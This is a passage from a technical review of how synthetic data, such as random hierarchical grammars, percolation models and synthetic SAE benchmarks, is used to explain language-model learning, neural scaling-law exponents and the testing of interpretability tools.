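2. Put strings with similar frequencies into one group, since these are synonyms.
3. Replace each string with the name of its group and start again on the shorter sentence.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm recovers every hidden level below the root if the number of sentences is at least a constant times

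[vm + vm³/(1 − f)] log(Lvm/δ).

The depth L appears only inside the logarithm, so the requirement is about vm³ for any depth, compared with vm^(L+1) for predicting tokens. For v = 16, m = 4 and L = 4, leaving out constants and logarithms, these are 1,024 and 16,384.

| Levels L | Predicting tokens | Predicting internal representations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 260,000 | 1,000 |
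| 8 | 4.2 million | 1,000 |

The proof assumes that all permitted strings are about equally common, that different hidden symbols have sufficiently different neighbours, and that the clustering method tolerates small errors. The algorithm cannot recover the class at the root, because nothing in unlabelled text shows which top-level strings belong to the same class. About vm labelled examples are enough to recover it.

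Korchinski and colleagues found the same scaling in data2vec, an existing training method that does no explicit clustering. It uses two copies of a network, a student that receives a sentence with some symbols masked and a teacher that receives the complete sentence. The student learns to predict the teacher's internal activity at the masked positions, while the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. At first, the teacher's activity mainly reflects the visible symbols, so the student learns the first hidden level. The teacher then acquires that level too, and it becomes part of what the student learns to predict next.

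On four-level grammars, the number of sentences that data2vec needed grew as m^2.8, consistent with m³ within the uncertainty. Transformers of the same size that predicted masked symbols followed the m⁵ scaling. The explanation of data2vec's scaling is not a full proof because it relies on two assumptions. The first is that the hidden symbols already learned can be read linearly from the teacher's activity, which Korchinski and colleagues checked numerically. The second is that gradient descent learns any correlation large enough to detect.

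Swapping synonyms in the input gave more direct evidence. At about vm³ training sentences, the network began to represent synonyms more similarly than unrelated strings, and this threshold was the same for all three hidden levels. If data2vec builds the levels by itself, stacking several such networks in an explicit hierarchy may add little. The theory has not been tested on natural language. Korchinski and colleagues propose comparing data2vec with next-token prediction on increasing amounts of natural-language text.

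### What transformers compute on harder grammars

Sample-complexity results show how much data a network needs but not what it computes after training. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied what trained networks compute, using grammars that are difficult to parse even for someone who knows the rules. Each rule produces two or three symbols, and sentences can be up to 729 symbols long. The hardest grammars have only three symbols per level, so a short stretch of text is compatible with many parse trees.

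The textbook way to parse a sentence is dynamic programming, which finds every hidden symbol that could produce each short stretch of the sentence, then combines adjacent stretches into longer ones until it has covered the whole sentence. Transformers the size of GPT-2 small learned the grammars well enough to complete most sentences correctly. Versions that encoded relative positions did best. On the hard grammars, the version with GPT-2's original position encoding did worse than one whose attention was a fixed, uniform average over earlier text.

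Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the hidden symbols from the transformer's internal activity. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, although the transformer had never seen those symbols. Attention also tended to link the end of one phrase to the ends of earlier neighbouring phrases, as dynamic programming requires.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, and the attention patterns show that it could move along suitable routes, but neither establishes that the transformer carries out the algorithm. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs transformers that perform this kind of parsing, which proves that the architecture is capable of it but not that training finds the same solution.

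In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) made a sharper comparison possible by cutting off the hierarchy at a chosen level. In their full model, a root symbol produces a binary tree with 16 symbols in the bottom row. In a filtered version with cut-off k, the 2^k symbols at the k-th level below the root are drawn independently given the root, each with the same probabilities as in the full model. Below that level, the tree is generated as in the full model. With k = 2, for example, the text consists of four blocks of four symbols, connected only through the root. Belief propagation gives the exact answer for each version.

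Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained transformers to identify the root from filtered data, then tested them on data from the full model. The transformers were as accurate as belief propagation that wrongly assumed the filtered model. Learning to be accurate would not by itself explain why they matched these mistaken predictions so closely. When transformers were trained on the full model, their predictions first resembled those of belief propagation for the most heavily filtered version, then those for progressively less filtered versions, adding longer correlations at each stage. Transformers trained to predict masked symbols went through the same sequence.

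The tests used data unlike the training data, so they provide more information than probes about which function the transformer computes. But different algorithms can compute the same function, and the evidence about the transformer's internal steps is again indirect. It consists of attention maps that mirror the tree and a plausible way to carry out belief propagation within a transformer.

### Abrupt gains in ability

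In the random hierarchy model, the loss drops abruptly whenever a new level of correlations becomes measurable. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) explains sudden gains differently, using a formal language that combines a grammar with restrictions on which properties each entity can have. Transformers began to improve quickly on narrower tasks once they had learned these general structures.

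The explanation comes from percolation theory, which studies when random links join separate points into one large cluster. Here an entity and a property are linked if they occur together in the training data. If two entities share some properties, a learner can guess that they share others, and once a large cluster forms, the learner can make such guesses about many entity-property pairs it has never seen. In a random network of N₁ entities and N₂ properties, a large cluster appears at about √(N₁N₂) links. With 1,000 entities and 10,000 properties, that is about 3,200 of the 10 million possible pairs. The percolation model explains how a steady increase in data can cause a sudden gain, and how the amount of data at which the gain occurs should change with the size of the language. Even if the gain occurred at the predicted point, that would not show that the transformer stores such a network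 of links.

### How these grammars differ from natural language

The artificial grammars are harder than English in some ways and much simpler in others. Allen-Zhu and Li note that a grammar derived from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English sentences, has little local ambiguity and produces sentences averaging only 28 tokens. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters can learn it. But that grammar describes only how word types are arranged. Predicting real text also requires knowledge of what words mean and of the world, which none of these grammars contain.

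The random hierarchy model also simplifies syntax. All its sentences have the same tree, its rules are equally likely, and no string has two possible parents. Cagnetta and Wyart attribute the sharp steps in its correlations to these assumptions. Garnier-Brun and colleagues gave their rules unequal probabilities, and the steps disappeared. Context-free rules also don't capture some constructions in natural languages. The levels of the random hierarchy model exclude recursion, in which a phrase contains another phrase of the same kind. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) uses hierarchical n-gram models, which predict a word from a limited context, as controlled approximations of real language.

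Text can also fit both a hierarchical rule and a simpler one based on word order. Cagnetta and Wyart cite experiments on such ambiguous data in which neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the hierarchical rule rather than the simpler one.

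## Where do power-law learning curves come from?

As language models train on more text, their loss on new text falls along a smooth curve, which researchers describe with the formula

loss = E + B n^(−q).

Here n is the number of training examples or tokens, E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited data, and B and q are constants. Ten times as much data divides the loss above E by 10^q, which is 10 when q = 1, about 2 when q = 0.3 and about 1.26 when q = 0.1. The loss follows a similar law in the number of parameters, N. Data models can produce these scaling laws in at least four ways, and each gives a different formula for the exponent.

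### A covariance spectrum with a long tail

In the simplest explanation, the power law in the learning curve comes from a power law in the covariance spectrum of the data. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) analyses regression on N random features of a large set of latent coordinates. If the variance along the i-th principal direction is i^(−(1+α)), and the label is a linear function of the coordinates with random coefficients, then each direction contributes to the label roughly in proportion to its variance.

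A student with n examples and many more features can learn roughly the first n directions. Its error is the label variance in the directions it misses,

Σ_{i>n} i^(−(1+α)) ≈ n^(−α)/α,

so q = α. If there are fewer features than examples, the features run out first and N replaces n. The loss therefore falls as a power of whichever resource is scarcer, and levels off if only the other one grows, as it does in language models. Each extra example lets the student learn about one more direction, and it needs one more feature to represent that direction. With suitable regularisation, the best policy is therefore to increase n and N in proportion.

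Independent inputs of equal variance do not produce a scaling law. If the label is a noise-free linear function of d such inputs, the shortest coefficient vector that fits n < d examples leaves, on average, a fraction 1 − n/d of the label variance unexplained. Increasing n from d/100 to d/10 lowers this fraction only from 0.99 to 0.90, and it reaches zero at n = d. The data lack the long tail of directions with decreasing variance that would make the error fall steadily over many orders of magnitude.

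The tail also has to be long enough, because in Maloney and colleagues' model the power law breaks down once n or N exceeds the number of latent coordinates. The covariance of CIFAR10 pixels has only 3,072 eigenvalues, so regression on raw pixels would have no directions left to learn beyond that point. Nonlinear features extend the tail, which Maloney and colleagues consider an essential part of what neural networks contribute to scaling.

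Bordelon and colleagues' theory of kernel regression similarly writes the test error as a sum over the kernel's eigenfunctions. If the i-th eigenfunction accounts for a share of the label variance proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the error again falls as n^(−α), unless these shares shrink much faster than the kernel's eigenvalues. But these theories assume fixed features, whereas language models learn theirs. On the random hierarchy model, networks whose features hardly changed could not learn the task at all.

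### Cutting up a low-dimensional surface

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive the exponent from the intrinsic dimension D of the data. They model a network as dividing the region the data occupy into about N small cubes and approximating the target function separately in each. Each cube has a side of about N^(−1/D).

If the approximation is constant within each cube, its error is proportional to the side, and the squared error falls as N^(−2/D). Networks with ReLU units compute piecewise linear functions, which do better. The error of a linear approximation to a smooth function is proportional to the square of the side, so the squared error falls as

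N^(−4/D).

The cross-entropy loss gives the same exponent, because its excess over the minimum is quadratic in small errors. Spigler and colleagues' kernel theory also gives 4/D as the exponent for the number of examples, if the target function has two derivatives.

Sharma and Kaplan treat 4/D as a lower limit on the exponent, since a network may exploit simple structure in the target. They demonstrated this with teachers that add up separate functions of three inputs each. The exponent was about that of a single three-input function, although the measured intrinsic dimension was the sum of the dimensions of all the functions. For ordinary teachers with 2 to 19 inputs, 4 divided by the measured exponent closely matched the intrinsic dimension of the student's last hidden layer.

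A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR10 also fitted the formula, but language models did not. Their published parameter exponent of 0.076 would require a dimension of about 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in the final layer of a small GPT-2 model. The formula could still be a lower limit on the exponent, since 4/90 is about 0.044, but it doesn't predict the exponent for text. The dimension estimates are unreliable above about 20 and usually too low, so the true gap may be larger.

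The manifold and spectral explanations are closely related. In D dimensions, the number of waves with frequency below k grows as k^D, so the i-th wave has a frequency of about i^(1/D). If their variance falls as k^(−s), it therefore falls as i^(−s/D), which is a power-law spectrum. Bahri and colleagues used this kind of connection to extend Sharma and Kaplan's theory from parameters to training examples. The connection also explains how data with few intrinsic dimensions can have a long covariance spectrum, since nonlinear functions of even a few coordinates can vary in any number of directions.

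### Skills with heavy-tailed frequencies

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that models learn many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and learns the most useful skills first. Suppose each prediction depends on a single skill, and predictions that need skill k occur with frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)). A model that has learned the first K skills then fails on a fraction

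Σ_{k>K} k^(−(1+α)) ∝ K^(−α)

of the predictions. The sum is the same as for the covariance spectrum, but the number of skills learned grows more slowly than the number of examples. If a skill takes a fixed number of relevant examples to learn, then n examples are enough for skill K when n K^(−(1+α)) reaches that number. So K grows as n^(1/(1+α)), and the excess loss falls as

n^(−α/(1+α)).

When α = 0.5, a model trained on ten times as much data learns about 4.6 times as many skills, and its excess loss falls by a factor of about 2.2. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, K is proportional to N, so a model with ten times as many parameters has about 3.2 times less excess loss. Hutter had earlier derived the data exponent for a learner that needs to see each feature only once.

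Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 tasks whose frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. The first 500 bits of the input indicate the task, and the answer is the parity of three particular bits among the remaining 100. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, at a different training-set size for each task. The average loss over all tasks approximately followed the predicted power laws.

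For real text, they used the Pythia models. The loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than just one, so under this theory most tokens would depend on several skills. To estimate skill frequencies, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted correctly and confidently, and clustered them by the gradient of the loss on each token. Predicting tokens with similar gradients presumably involves the same parts of the network. One cluster consisted of tokens that continue numerical sequences.

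The sizes of these clusters fell roughly as the −1.24 power of their rank, whereas the measured parameter exponent of 0.083 implied a power of −1.083. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of the slope at 0.2 or more, so the two values are compatible. But α is the slope's magnitude minus 1, so with an uncertainty of 0.2 it could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.44. Ten times as many parameters could therefore divide the excess loss by as little as 1.1 or as much as 2.8.

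The theory also predicts that the data exponent, α/(1+α), is smaller than the parameter exponent, α. Sharma and Kaplan noted that in almost all published measurements the data exponent was slightly larger. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the number of skills learned is proportional to the number of training steps. The exponent for training steps then equals the parameter exponent, which the paper describes as closer to published results. However, if skill frequencies fall exactly as 1/k, both models predict an exponent of zero, which disagrees with observation.

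### Grammars with common and rare rules

Models with separate skills leave out how knowledge builds on other knowledge. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) combines heavy-tailed frequencies with the random hierarchy model. The rules are equally likely at every level except one, where the k-th rule for each symbol has probability f_k proportional to k^(−(1+α)).

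For classification, suppose the unequal rules are at the bottom level. A string that the k-th rule produces has a correlation with the class proportional to f_k, while the sampling noise in that correlation is proportional to √f_k. Comparing the two, as in the original model, shows that learning the rule takes about

v m^(L−1)/f_k

examples, when the number of classes equals the vocabulary size v. As before, the grammar has L levels, with m rules per symbol and s symbols per rule. An input contains s^(L−1) strings at the bottom level, and the network classifies it correctly only if it knows the rules behind all of them. The classification error after n examples is therefore

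1 − (total probability of the known rules)^(s^(L−1)),

which for large n becomes approximately

s^(L−1) [n/(v m^(L−1))]^(−α/(1+α)).

The exponent is the same as for separate skills, but the hierarchy determines when the power law begins. When v = m = 25, it begins after roughly 625 examples with two levels and roughly 390,000 with four. A network trained on fewer examples might appear not to learn at all.

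Deep convolutional networks followed the predicted curves for several values of α and m, and it made little difference whether the unequal rules were at the top or the bottom. The derivation assumes that a network learns a rule as soon as the rule's effect on correlations exceeds the noise. Memorisation cannot explain these curves, because the probability of any particular input shrinks exponentially with its length.

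Predicting the last symbol of a sentence gives a different result. With equally likely rules, each new level of the tree takes about m² times as many sentences to learn. It also multiplies the remaining excess loss by f, the fraction of possible strings that the grammar permits. The steps in the learning curve therefore follow an overall power law with

q = log(1/f)/(2 log m).

For v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, this gives q = 1/3. Making the bottom rules unequally likely changes the limiting loss and smooths the steps, but does not change q. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart confirmed this with four-layer transformers, for distributions ranging from equally likely rules to a single rule per symbol. So a power law in word frequencies need not be the cause of the power law in a language model's learning curve.

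### Predicting exponents from text

All four explanations have a parameter that researchers can adjust to fit a curve. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, February 2026) instead predicts data exponents from two measurements of real text.

The first measurement is how quickly correlations between tokens weaken with distance. They compared pair frequencies with products of single-token frequencies, as Cagnetta and Wyart had, but took the largest singular value of the resulting matrix as the correlation strength. This strength falls roughly as t^(−β) with distance t. The second measurement is how much longer context helps prediction. The conditional entropy is the lowest average loss any predictor can reach given only the previous t tokens, and its gap from its limiting value shrinks roughly as t^(−γ).

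The derivation starts from Cagnetta and Wyart's estimate of usable context, by which n tokens of training text reveal correlations up to a distance of about n^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to use all the context within that distance, the excess loss is the entropy that still remains there. It falls as n^(−γ/(2β)), so

q = γ/(2β).

The result for grammars is a special case, with β = log m/log s and γ = log(1/f)/log s.

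They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each training-set size, they trained a separate GPT-2-style transformer and tuned its settings.

| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
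| Predicted q | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed q, first five points of the curve | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Observed q, all points | 0.149–0.175 | 0.147–0.161 |

The observed ranges are 95% confidence intervals and overlap with the predictions, though on TinyStories the exponent drifts downwards as the fit includes larger training sets. According to the theory, the curve should flatten when the usable context approaches the longest context the model accepts. Cagnetta and colleagues tried to limit this effect by using the lowest loss among models with different context lengths.

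The formula also predicts how the loss depends on context length. If L_t is the loss with t tokens of context, plotting t^γ L_t against n/t^(2β) should make the curves for all t coincide. This worked well for the GPT-2-style models on both data sets. For a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, the curves matched best with β at about 0.65 instead of 0.88. With β = 0.65, the formula gives q = 0.25, but that model's learning curve was compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues did not explain the discrepancy.

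Although γ comes from the losses of models trained on the most data, using it to predict learning curves isn't circular, because γ describes how loss changes with context length and q describes how it changes with the amount of training text. The estimates of γ also agreed across several architectures, including non-transformers. For context lengths up to 12, Cagnetta and colleagues checked that the loss approached its limit faster than n^(−q), as the derivation requires.

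The tests cover only a few tens of tokens of usable context, while current language models accept more than 100,000. For WikiText, the estimate of γ comes from three context lengths, and correlations beyond about 32 tokens follow a different power law.

Another limitation of the fits is that they treat the loss itself as a power law, without subtracting the irreducible loss E. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found that leaving out E changed the exponent for the Pythia models by a factor of nearly two. For example, if the loss is 1 + x^(−0.5), it falls from 2 to 1.1 between x = 1 and x = 100, and a straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes gives an exponent of 0.13 instead of 0.5. The paper's fits that include E gave data exponents of about 0.4 to 0.5 for web text, well above the values for TinyStories and WikiText. The texts and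 models also differ, so E may not account for the whole gap. The predictions for TinyStories and WikiText still match the curves over the measured range, because both sides of the comparison leave out E, but neither exponent necessarily describes how the loss finally approaches E.

The same correction affects the manifold theory. If including E also doubled the published exponent of 0.076 for language models, 4/q would fall from 53 to about 26, even further below the measured dimension of more than 90.

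### Power laws from random walks

Barkeshli and colleagues also asked whether a scaling law requires any power law in the data. They drew a random graph with 8,192 nodes, connecting each pair with the same small probability, and generated sequences by moving repeatedly from a node to a random neighbour. Nodes have similar numbers of neighbours, about 13 on average, and correlations along a sequence decay exponentially. Yet when two-layer transformers learned to predict the next node, the excess loss fell approximately as a power of both n and N.

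A learner that only counted how often each node follows each other node would already produce a power law in n. The squared error of a frequency estimated from n observations is proportional to 1/n, and so is the excess cross-entropy, which gives q = 1. The graph has about 107,000 transition probabilities, of which about 98,000 can vary freely. Once every transition has occurred many times, the excess loss from counting is therefore about 49,000/n. The loss keeps falling because the estimates keep getting more precise, even though there is no further structure to discover.

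The transformers had a data exponent of 0.75, so their loss fell more slowly than with counting. None of the explanations above accounts for this value, or for the power law in N. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that training may find good solutions more easily in larger models, or that power laws may develop in a network's internal activity even when the data have none. The results were qualitatively similar when the graph itself had a power law, with a few nodes having very many neighbours.

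To connect these walks with language, they trained two-layer transformers on progressively more realistic text. The simplest text came from a bigram model, which chooses each token using only the previous one, with frequencies measured from web text. They then used text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers, and finally the web text itself.

| Training sequences | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
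|---|---|---|
| Walks on the random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Bigram text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The results in the table use maximal update parameterisation, a method of setting initial weights and learning rates. In a separate run on web text with the standard method and a longer context, the parameter exponent was 0.35 and the data exponent 0.51. The exponents therefore depend on the training set-up as well as the data, and changing the set-up can change which exponent is larger.

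The evidence that these curves are power laws comes mainly from comparing power-law fits with exponential fits. For the dependence on n, the power law's squared error was typically 50 to 100 times smaller. This rules out an exponential, but other smooth curves might fit equally well over the same range. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that the fitted exponents depended on which part of the curve they used, and that they had to search carefully for good training settings to get the random-graph results.

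### What does a matching exponent prove?

Each explanation can reproduce almost any single exponent if its parameter is free. The table shows what each would need to give the predicted TinyStories value of q = 0.185.

| Explanation | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Covariance spectrum | variances that fall as i^(−1.185) |
| Low-dimensional manifold | about 22 dimensions |
| Separate skills | frequencies that fall as k^(−1.23) |
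| Text statistics | γ/(2β) = 0.185 |

A match therefore counts as evidence only if someone has measured the parameter separately. Sharma and Kaplan did this for images with some success, and Michaud and colleagues attempted it for text, but with a very wide margin of error. The text-statistics theory has passed the most precise test of this kind on language, though on only two data sets. The explanations also overlap. A smooth manifold can produce a power-law spectrum, and percolation models offer a way to unite manifolds with separate skills.

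One interpretation is that scaling laws reflect only the covariance of the data. Any data with the same spectrum would then give the same learning curve, whether or not they had the structure that makes language models useful. Maloney and colleagues' model supports part of this interpretation. Its random features never adapt to the data, yet it still produces a scaling law, so a power law is not evidence that a network has learned good representations.

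The experiments don't fit the stronger claim that covariance also determines the curve for language models. Walks on a random graph have no power law in their correlations but still produce scaling laws. Bigram text has the same frequencies of adjacent token pairs as web text, apart from very rare pairs that Barkeshli and colleagues removed, but its parameter exponent is about twice as large. However, it lacks the longer-range correlations of real text, so the two don't have equal covariance. In the text-statistics theory, β depends only on pairs of tokens, but γ depends on how well whole passages predict the next token. The clone experiments also suggest that covariance isn't enough, since networks trained on images without the higher cumulants ended up far less accurate.

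A second interpretation attributes scaling laws to structure at every scale, such as a hierarchy in which each level has many more features than the one above but each feature is rarer. Suppose each level has b times as many features as the previous one, and learning all of them reduces the loss by r times as much, with r slightly below 1. After learning ℓ levels, a model has about b^ℓ features, and the remaining reducible loss is proportional to r^ℓ. The loss therefore falls as a power of the number of features learned, with exponent log(1/r)/log b. If b = 10 and r = 0.8, the exponent is about 0.1. This would explain the origin of heavy-tailed skill frequencies. If r were much smaller, a few coarse features would be enough, and if it were above 1, nearly all the possible improvement would come from details too fine for the model to learn.

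However, hierarchy alone does not guarantee a power law. In the random hierarchy model, classification gives a power law only when the production rules have unequal probabilities, while next-symbol prediction gives one even when the probabilities are equal. The shape of the learning curve therefore depends on the task as well as the data. Hierarchy is not necessary either, since the random graph has none and still gives a power law.

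The second interpretation also holds that a well-designed network's exponent reflects its data, so architecture should hardly affect it. The agreement between architectures on TinyStories supports this. But on the random hierarchy model, convolutional networks need only about m times as many sentences to learn each new level, while transformers need about m² times as many. The exponent for convolutional networks is therefore twice as large on the same data.

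Grammars would also allow a more direct test of the text-statistics formula, because an experimenter can change γ without changing β. With m = 8 and s = 2, increasing the vocabulary from 16 to 32 symbols doesn't change how fast correlations decay with distance. It lowers the fraction of permitted strings from 1/2 to 1/4, which raises the predicted exponent from 1/6 to 1/3.

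## Can data with known hidden variables test interpretability tools?

Artificial data can also help test interpretability tools, which are meant to recover what a neural network represents internally. Nobody can score these tools directly on a real language model, because nobody has a list of the things the model represents. With artificial data, researchers know the hidden variables and can check a tool's output against them. Allen-Zhu and Li, for instance, could measure how accurately their probes read hidden symbols only because they had written the grammar.

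Much of this work concerns one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). When a network processes an input, the activity of one layer is a vector of D numbers. Many researchers assume that this vector is a weighted sum of fixed directions, called features, with one for each concept, and that most of the weights are zero for any given input. An SAE is a small network that converts the vector into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions. If the method works, each of the SAE's units responds to one concept. The reconstruction error is easy to measure, but it can be low even when the learned directions are not the network's features.

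### Features that fire independently

Elhage and colleagues introduced the simplest test case in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Each input is a list of features. A feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. A small network squeezes the list into fewer dimensions and tries to restore it. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) writes the network as

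x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. When features are often active, the network stores only the most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When features are rarely active, it stores more of them than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. This is called superposition.

For example, five features can share two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose the columns have length 1 and only feature 1 is active, with value 1. Before the bias b, the five outputs are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 and the ReLU set every output except the first to zero, and slightly longer columns would bring the first back to 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both active with value 1, their outputs fall to zero and the only positive output belongs to feature 2, which is inactive,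 so the arrangement works only if such pairs are rarely active together.

Because W is known, we can check the output of a tool that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The tool should find one mechanism for each column of W. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* uses the toy network for this test.

These toys typically have fewer than ten features, and the features are independent, unlike concepts in language. A text about a golden retriever is also about a dog, and SAEs tend to go wrong on concepts related in this way. If "golden retriever" never occurs without "dog", an SAE can use one fewer active unit by storing both directions in the retriever unit and leaving the dog unit inactive for retrievers. The dog unit then appears to detect dogs but misses some breeds, an error that can't arise when features are independent.

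### Sixteen thousand features with correlations and a hierarchy

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with these dependencies. They skip the network and generate the activity vectors directly, from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each vector takes four steps:

1. Draw one Gaussian number per feature, with weak correlations between features, and switch a feature on if its number exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.25 for a feature that should be on 40% of the time and 3.29 for one that should be on 0.05% of the time.
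2. Switch off every feature whose parent is off. If several children of one parent are on, keep one at random.
3. Give each remaining feature a random positive strength, and scale a child's strength by its parent's.
4. Add up the feature directions, weighted by strength, plus a constant vector.

The hierarchy has 128 trees with four children per parent and three levels below the root, which covers 10,880 features. Firing rates follow a power law, and about 34 features are on at once. With the published settings, two features' Gaussian numbers in step 1 typically have a correlation of only about 0.05, so most of the dependence between features comes from the trees.

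Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 units each, fewer than the number of features, because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer units than features too. They measured how well each unit detected its best-matching feature using the F1 score, which combines the share of the unit's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances that the unit detects. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Logistic regression trained on the same vectors with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the vectors contain enough information to detect those features accurately. The comparison somewhat favors logistic regression, because SAEs receive no labels.

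Matryoshka SAEs scored best but reconstructed the vectors poorly. They are trained to reconstruct each vector from the first 128 units alone, from the first 512, from the first 2,048 and from all 4,096. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose units one at a time and subtract each unit's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the vectors best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the vectors even better but recovered the features less well, because they were fitting the accidental overlaps between directions.

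So reconstruction is a bad guide to whether an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues reached the same conclusion on different artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Three of the four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

The ranking of Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs matches the one researchers see on language models, which is some evidence that the artificial vectors are realistic. However, I would not rely heavily on it when choosing a design.

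Matryoshka training was designed for nested concepts, and two thirds of the benchmark's features sit in trees, so the benchmark may favour it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound. An SAE that fails when every feature is a fixed direction is unlikely to work on a language model, where some features may not be fixed directions. Passing would prove much less, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchies go, and so which settings would make the benchmark realistic.

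### Testing the tests

Known features can also show whether the scores researchers use on real models are meaningful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench vectors and added an ideal one, built from 4,096 true directions and their exact strengths. Chanin then computed three standard scores for each SAE and compared them with how closely its directions matched the true ones.

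Sparse probing, which checks whether a classifier can detect a concept from a handful of SAE units, tracked the true match well. With 16 units, its rank correlation with the true match was 0.82 on tasks that mixed features inside and outside the SAE's expected range. But it saturated on single features, where nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 although their true match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Targeted probe perturbation removes the units tied to one class and checks whether only that class's classifier gets worse. At its standard setting, its correlation with the true match was −0.03. Spurious correlation removal checks whether deleting the units for an irrelevant concept stops a classifier from relying on that concept. At its standard setting, its correlation with the true match was 0.65, but it ranked the ideal SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When it deleted 500 units, the correlation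 was −0.64.

Both scores were also unreliable on Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model from Google, so the evidence against them is not limited to artificial vectors. With 500 units deleted, the scores got worse as the SAEs trained. Two other common scores could not be tested on artificial vectors, because one needs features with a meaning in words and the other needs a real language model to intervene on.

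### Percolation clusters as a data set

SynthSAEBench simulates the activity inside a network, but not the data that would give rise to it. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) models the data, using percolation theory on a grid in d dimensions. Each site of the grid represents a possible input and is occupied with probability p, independently of the others. An input can occur only if its site is occupied, and neighbouring occupied sites belong to the same cluster.

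This picture rests on two assumptions. The first is that a useful target function consists of many functions, as when a language model writes a sonnet for one prompt and Python for another. Inputs in one cluster share a function, so a learner can generalise between them. The second is that the input format is unrelated to the structure of the world, so the occupied sites look random in that format. Brill expects the theory to apply only to the extent that the second assumption holds. That assumption fails, for instance, for a table of hand-made features, because its columns are designed to be meaningful.

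In high dimensions, loops of neighbouring sites are so rare that a cluster is practically a tree. Each site has 2d neighbours. A path that arrives from one of them finds, on average, (2d − 1)p occupied sites among the rest. If this number is below 1, every cluster eventually stops growing, and if it is above 1, some grow without limit. The critical probability is therefore

p_c = 1/(2d − 1),

or about 0.005 for d = 100. Exactly at this point, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2).

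Critical clusters also have a fractal dimension of 4, whatever the dimension of the grid, meaning the number of points within a distance R grows as R⁴. In a large critical tree, about ℓ² points lie within ℓ steps of a given point. The branches wander like random walks, so ℓ steps cover a distance of about √ℓ. Covering a distance R therefore takes about R² steps, and about (R²)² = R⁴ points lie within that many steps.

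### Manifolds and skills in one model

This gives Brill a way to combine two explanations of scaling laws. Each cluster has its own function, like one of Michaud and colleagues' separate skills, and approximating that function is a problem in four dimensions, like Sharma and Kaplan's manifold. If the k-th largest cluster contributes k^(−(1+α)) to the loss, and the model devotes n_k adjustable pieces to it, the remaining loss is

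Σ_k k^(−(1+α)) n_k^(−c/4),

where c is 2 for piecewise constant functions and 4 for piecewise linear ones, such as those of ReLU networks. The slower of the two processes sets the exponent. Brill derives α = 1. For a ReLU network, c/4 is also 1, so the two explanations meet at the critical point. For the number of training examples, the slower process is finding new clusters, which gives an exponent of α/(1 + α) = 0.5. Above p_c, one giant cluster dominates and only the manifold explanation remains.

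The step to α = 1 has a problem. Brill ranks clusters using the share of sites that lie in clusters of size s or more, which falls as s^(−1/2), and concludes that the k-th largest cluster has a size proportional to k^(−2). But the number of clusters above size s falls as s^(−3/2), so the k-th largest should be proportional to k^(−2/3). With such a slow decline, most of the data lie in small clusters, and the predicted exponents no longer follow. Brill's simulations could not reveal this because they grew each cluster from a starting site, which favours large clusters and does produce the k^(−2) ranking.

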